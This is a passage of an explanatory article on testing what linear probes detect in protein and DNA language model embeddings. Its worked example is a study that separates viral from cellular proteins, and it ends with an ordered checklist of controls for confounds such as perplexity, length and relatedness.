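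The 73.1% depends on which sequences are included in the analysis. Artificial sequences made up 23% of the points and were designed to be extreme. The paper doesn't include a PCA of viral and cellular proteins together without the artificial sequences, which would better test how much of the natural variation follows perplexity.

Two other kinds of model gave similar results, with correlations of 0.903 for ProGen2, which predicts amino acids from left to right, and 0.951 for EvoDiff, a diffusion model. For every model, the embeddings came from just before the output. The output step computes confident or uncertain predictions from these vectors, which may be why confidence accounts for so much of their variance. Embeddings from earlier layers could give different results.

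### Why viral proteins are harder to predict

Bigot and colleagues tested whether ESMC-600M predicts cellular proteins better simply because they were in its training data. They used 1,723 cellular proteins added to Swiss-Prot, a database of manually reviewed proteins, after the model's release. These had a median perplexity of 5.3, much closer to the 3.2 for older cellular proteins than to the 15.3 for viral ones. Memorising exact sequences therefore can't explain most of the gap. But a new protein may have many close relatives in the training data, so the imbalance in that data could still be responsible.

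Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of how typical a protein is. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) shows that appending a copy of a protein's sequence to the original lowers the perplexity of some models to about 1, because they can predict each half from the other. So a protein with many internal repeats can have a low perplexity even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

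### Data and split for the probe

For the probe, Bigot and colleagues used 5,203 proteins from viruses that infect humans and 5,197 cellular proteins from many kinds of organism. They divided the viral proteins into ten bands by length and sampled cellular proteins in the same length bands, so that length would be a poor predictor of the category.

They then clustered all 10,400 proteins, grouping those whose sequences were at least 30% identical over at least 80% of their length. They assigned each whole cluster to the training, validation or test set, in a 60/20/20 split.

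The probe was regularised logistic regression on standardised embeddings. The largest ESM2 model's embeddings have 5,120 dimensions, and the training set has about 6,240 proteins. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on embeddings of that size could fit almost any labelling of that many proteins, so only the test score is informative.

### The probe and its baselines

The probes had an AUROC of 0.967–0.997 (at least 0.97 for the larger models), compared with 0.883 for the best simple classifier, which used dipeptides (pairs of neighbouring amino acids). The paper gives no separate figures for length or amino acid composition.

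An earlier study, *Protein Language Models Expose Viral Immune Mimicry* (Ofer and Linial, 2025), reports how well length alone separates human proteins from those of viruses that infect vertebrates. The AUROC was 0.62 for length, 0.915 for length and short runs of amino acids together, and 0.996 for a linear probe on embeddings from another protein model. Bigot and colleagues matched lengths, so length should be even less useful in their data.

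They also ranked proteins by perplexity. For ProGen2, this gave an AUROC of 0.82 with the smallest model and 0.72 with the largest, while the linear probe improved from 0.975 to 0.993. The larger model predicted some viral proteins better, but a probe could still identify them as viral, which is good evidence that the probe uses more than perplexity. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of cellular proteins, the probe on ESMC-6B detected 96.7% of viral proteins and perplexity detected 39.2%. At 0.1%, the probe detected 83.4%, but the test set has only 1,034 cellular proteins, so one or two of them determine that cut-off.

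Comparing the probe with each baseline separately is too lenient, because the probe may combine several simple clues. For EvoDiff, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.88, almost the same as dipeptides. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed with equal variance in both categories, the best combination of them would have an AUROC of about 0.95. The probe on EvoDiff scored 0.986, so a joint baseline would probably score closer to the probe but still below it.

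In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) ran a joint test for five DNA models on 57 classification tasks. They trained a classifier on the frequencies of the 4,096 possible six-letter sequences, then trained it again with each model's embedding added in turn. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

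| Model | Mean change after adding the embedding | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|
| NTv3 | +0.072 | 46 |
| Caduceus | +0.022 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | −0.016 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | −0.034 | 18 |
| Evo 2 | −0.075 | 8 |

A negative change doesn't prove that the embedding contains nothing new, because extra inputs can make a classifier harder to train on limited data. Because the classifier was a random forest, which is nonlinear, an improvement doesn't show that the added information is linearly decodable.

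Civale and colleagues also used a stricter shuffle than the viral study did, one that reorders a DNA sequence but preserves the exact count of every six-letter sequence within it. After they shuffled the sequences and retrained a linear probe, the mean score fell by 0.079 for NTv3 and 0.030 for HyenaDNA. Both embeddings therefore contain useful information about order, although HyenaDNA's did not improve the joint classifier on average.

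### Harder negatives and held-out families

The viral proteins all came from viruses that infect humans, while the cellular ones came from organisms as different as bacteria and plants. A probe might detect this broad difference instead. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* (Hallee, Peleg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in datasets of interacting proteins. The true pairs almost always come from one species and the randomly assembled negative pairs from two, so a model can succeed by detecting whether the species match.

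Bigot and colleagues therefore retested the probes with only human proteins as negatives. The AUROC was at least 0.95 for every model with 35 million parameters or more, and 0.886 for the smallest model. This makes the broad explanation unlikely, but the test set had only 38 human proteins. If one of them scored above all the viral proteins instead of below them, the AUROC would fall by 0.026.

They also held out each of the 13 virus families with at least 50 proteins in turn and trained the probe on the rest. The median AUROC was 0.984, so the probe does not depend on having seen proteins from the same family. Only three results were below 0.92, all for retroviruses. Retroviruses have relatives within cellular genomes, including the human genome, so the boundary between the categories is less clear for them.

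The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers resampled individual test proteins instead of whole clusters. Also, 70% of the viral proteins come from five families, so the overall score mostly reflects those families.

### Open questions in the viral study

The study has no untrained-network baseline. Averaging random token vectors gives a linear function of amino acid composition, so a probe on an untrained network should do at least roughly as well as the composition baseline. The untrained network's accuracy may also depend on its architecture. *ProtModernBERT* reports that ESM2 and some other models kept much of their accuracy on several protein tasks without pretraining, while ProtBERT's performance collapsed.

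An untrained baseline would also help explain why larger models score better. ESM2's embeddings grow from 320 dimensions in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest. The extra dimensions can help a probe even on a random network, so they may account for some of the improvement.

Perplexity also needs a more direct control, such as comparing viral and cellular proteins within narrow bands of perplexity. In ESMC-6B, about 17% of human viral proteins, or nearly 900, have a perplexity below 5, which is typical of cellular proteins. But most of them probably come from papillomaviruses and retroviruses, the families that larger models predict much better. The influenza family, the largest in the dataset, would contribute little to the comparison.

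The source of the data is another possible confound. All the cellular proteins came from Swiss-Prot, while up to 620 of the viral ones came from a second database, RefSeq. The RefSeq proteins make up at most 12% of the viral set, so they can't account for the whole result. It would be easy to repeat the test without them.

Function is harder to control for, because viral proteins often do different jobs from cellular ones, such as forming the shell of a virus. The errors made by Ofer and Linial's probe suggest that a probe may respond to a protein's function instead of its origin. Theirs misclassified 9.5% of viral proteins and 1.9% of human ones, a difference partly explained by human proteins making up 73% of the data. The viral proteins it confidently labelled human included the Epstein–Barr virus's version of interleukin-10, a human immune protein. Comparing viral and cellular proteins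 with the same function would show how much of the probe's success comes from function.

ESM3-open's developers left viral sequences out of its training data, but probes could still separate viral proteins from cellular ones in its embeddings. Since the model can't have learned the category from viral examples, the probes must either combine features it learned from other proteins or detect how it responds to unfamiliar proteins.

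The study also doesn't test whether the models use the viral signal. In early results, fine-tuning on viral proteins lowered their perplexity and moved them closer to the cellular proteins without making the probe less accurate. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on poor prediction, but not that later computation uses the signal. A researcher could test for such use by taking viral and cellular proteins of similar perplexity, erasing the difference between their embeddings at an earlier layer, and checking whether this harms the model's predictions of hidden amino acids more than erasing random directions does.

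### A similar test on DNA models

*MINA*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether DNA models' embeddings can be used to predict which of five protein families a gene encodes, using 3,244 human genes. NT-v2 did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.828 and a Cohen's κ of 0.821, where 1 is perfect. A baseline that counts four-letter sequences in the same genes scored 0.672 and 0.702. The families are easier to predict from the model's embeddings, but the four-letter counts already capture much of the difference between families.

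The same alternative explanations apply, but relatedness is harder to control. Members of a protein family are usually homologous, so sequence similarity is part of what the label means. Keeping each family in a single split would leave the probe with no training examples of the families in the test set. The researcher can instead put close relatives within a family in the same split. An untrained network is an especially useful baseline here because sequence similarity matters so much. Perplexity could also be a confound if the model predicts some families better than others.

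*MINA* also replaces the coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies the protein, with a window of 196,608 letters around the start of the gene. Performance fell substantially for all four models. *MINA* concludes that the signal comes mainly from the coding sequence rather than the gene's surroundings. That is plausible, but pooling may also contribute to the drop. A coding sequence of 1,500 letters would make up less than 1% of the window, so averaging over the window could hide its signal even if the model represented the sequence well.

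### An ordered procedure

The steps below start with the data because later analysis often can't correct for flaws in a badly built dataset. Interventions come last because they are worth running only after simpler explanations have failed.

| Step | Alternative explanation it removes | In the viral study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the category, model, layer and pooling method in advance | One of many settings scored well by chance | Final layer and mean pooling for all models |
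| 2. Draw the categories from the same sources and match their lengths | The probe detects source or length | Lengths matched, but some viral proteins from a second database |
| 3. Cluster related examples and keep each cluster in one split | The probe recognises relatives of its training examples | Yes, at 30% identity |
| 4. Run PCA, compare the leading components with measured confounds, and repeat within each category | The visible separation comes from a confound | Yes, for perplexity |
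| 5. Tune the probe on validation data, score it on test data and resample whole clusters | The score comes from overfitting or chance | Separate test set, but resampling by protein |
| 6. Train a classifier on all the simple features together, then add the embedding | Simple features of the input are enough | Separate baselines only |
| 7. Train the same probe on several untrained networks | The architecture or width is enough | No |
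| 8. Compare the categories at similar perplexity | The probe detects how well the model predicts the input | Perplexity as a separate baseline only |
| 9. Hold out whole subgroups and use harder negatives | The probe recognises particular subgroups or a broad difference between datasets | Yes, but with only 38 human negatives |
| 10. Alter the information inside the model and measure its output | The information is present but unused | No |

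If the probe scores at chance in step 5, the researcher should first run a positive control and try other layers, pooling methods and a nonlinear probe. Steps 6 to 9 test explanations for a high score, so they can wait until a probe scores high.
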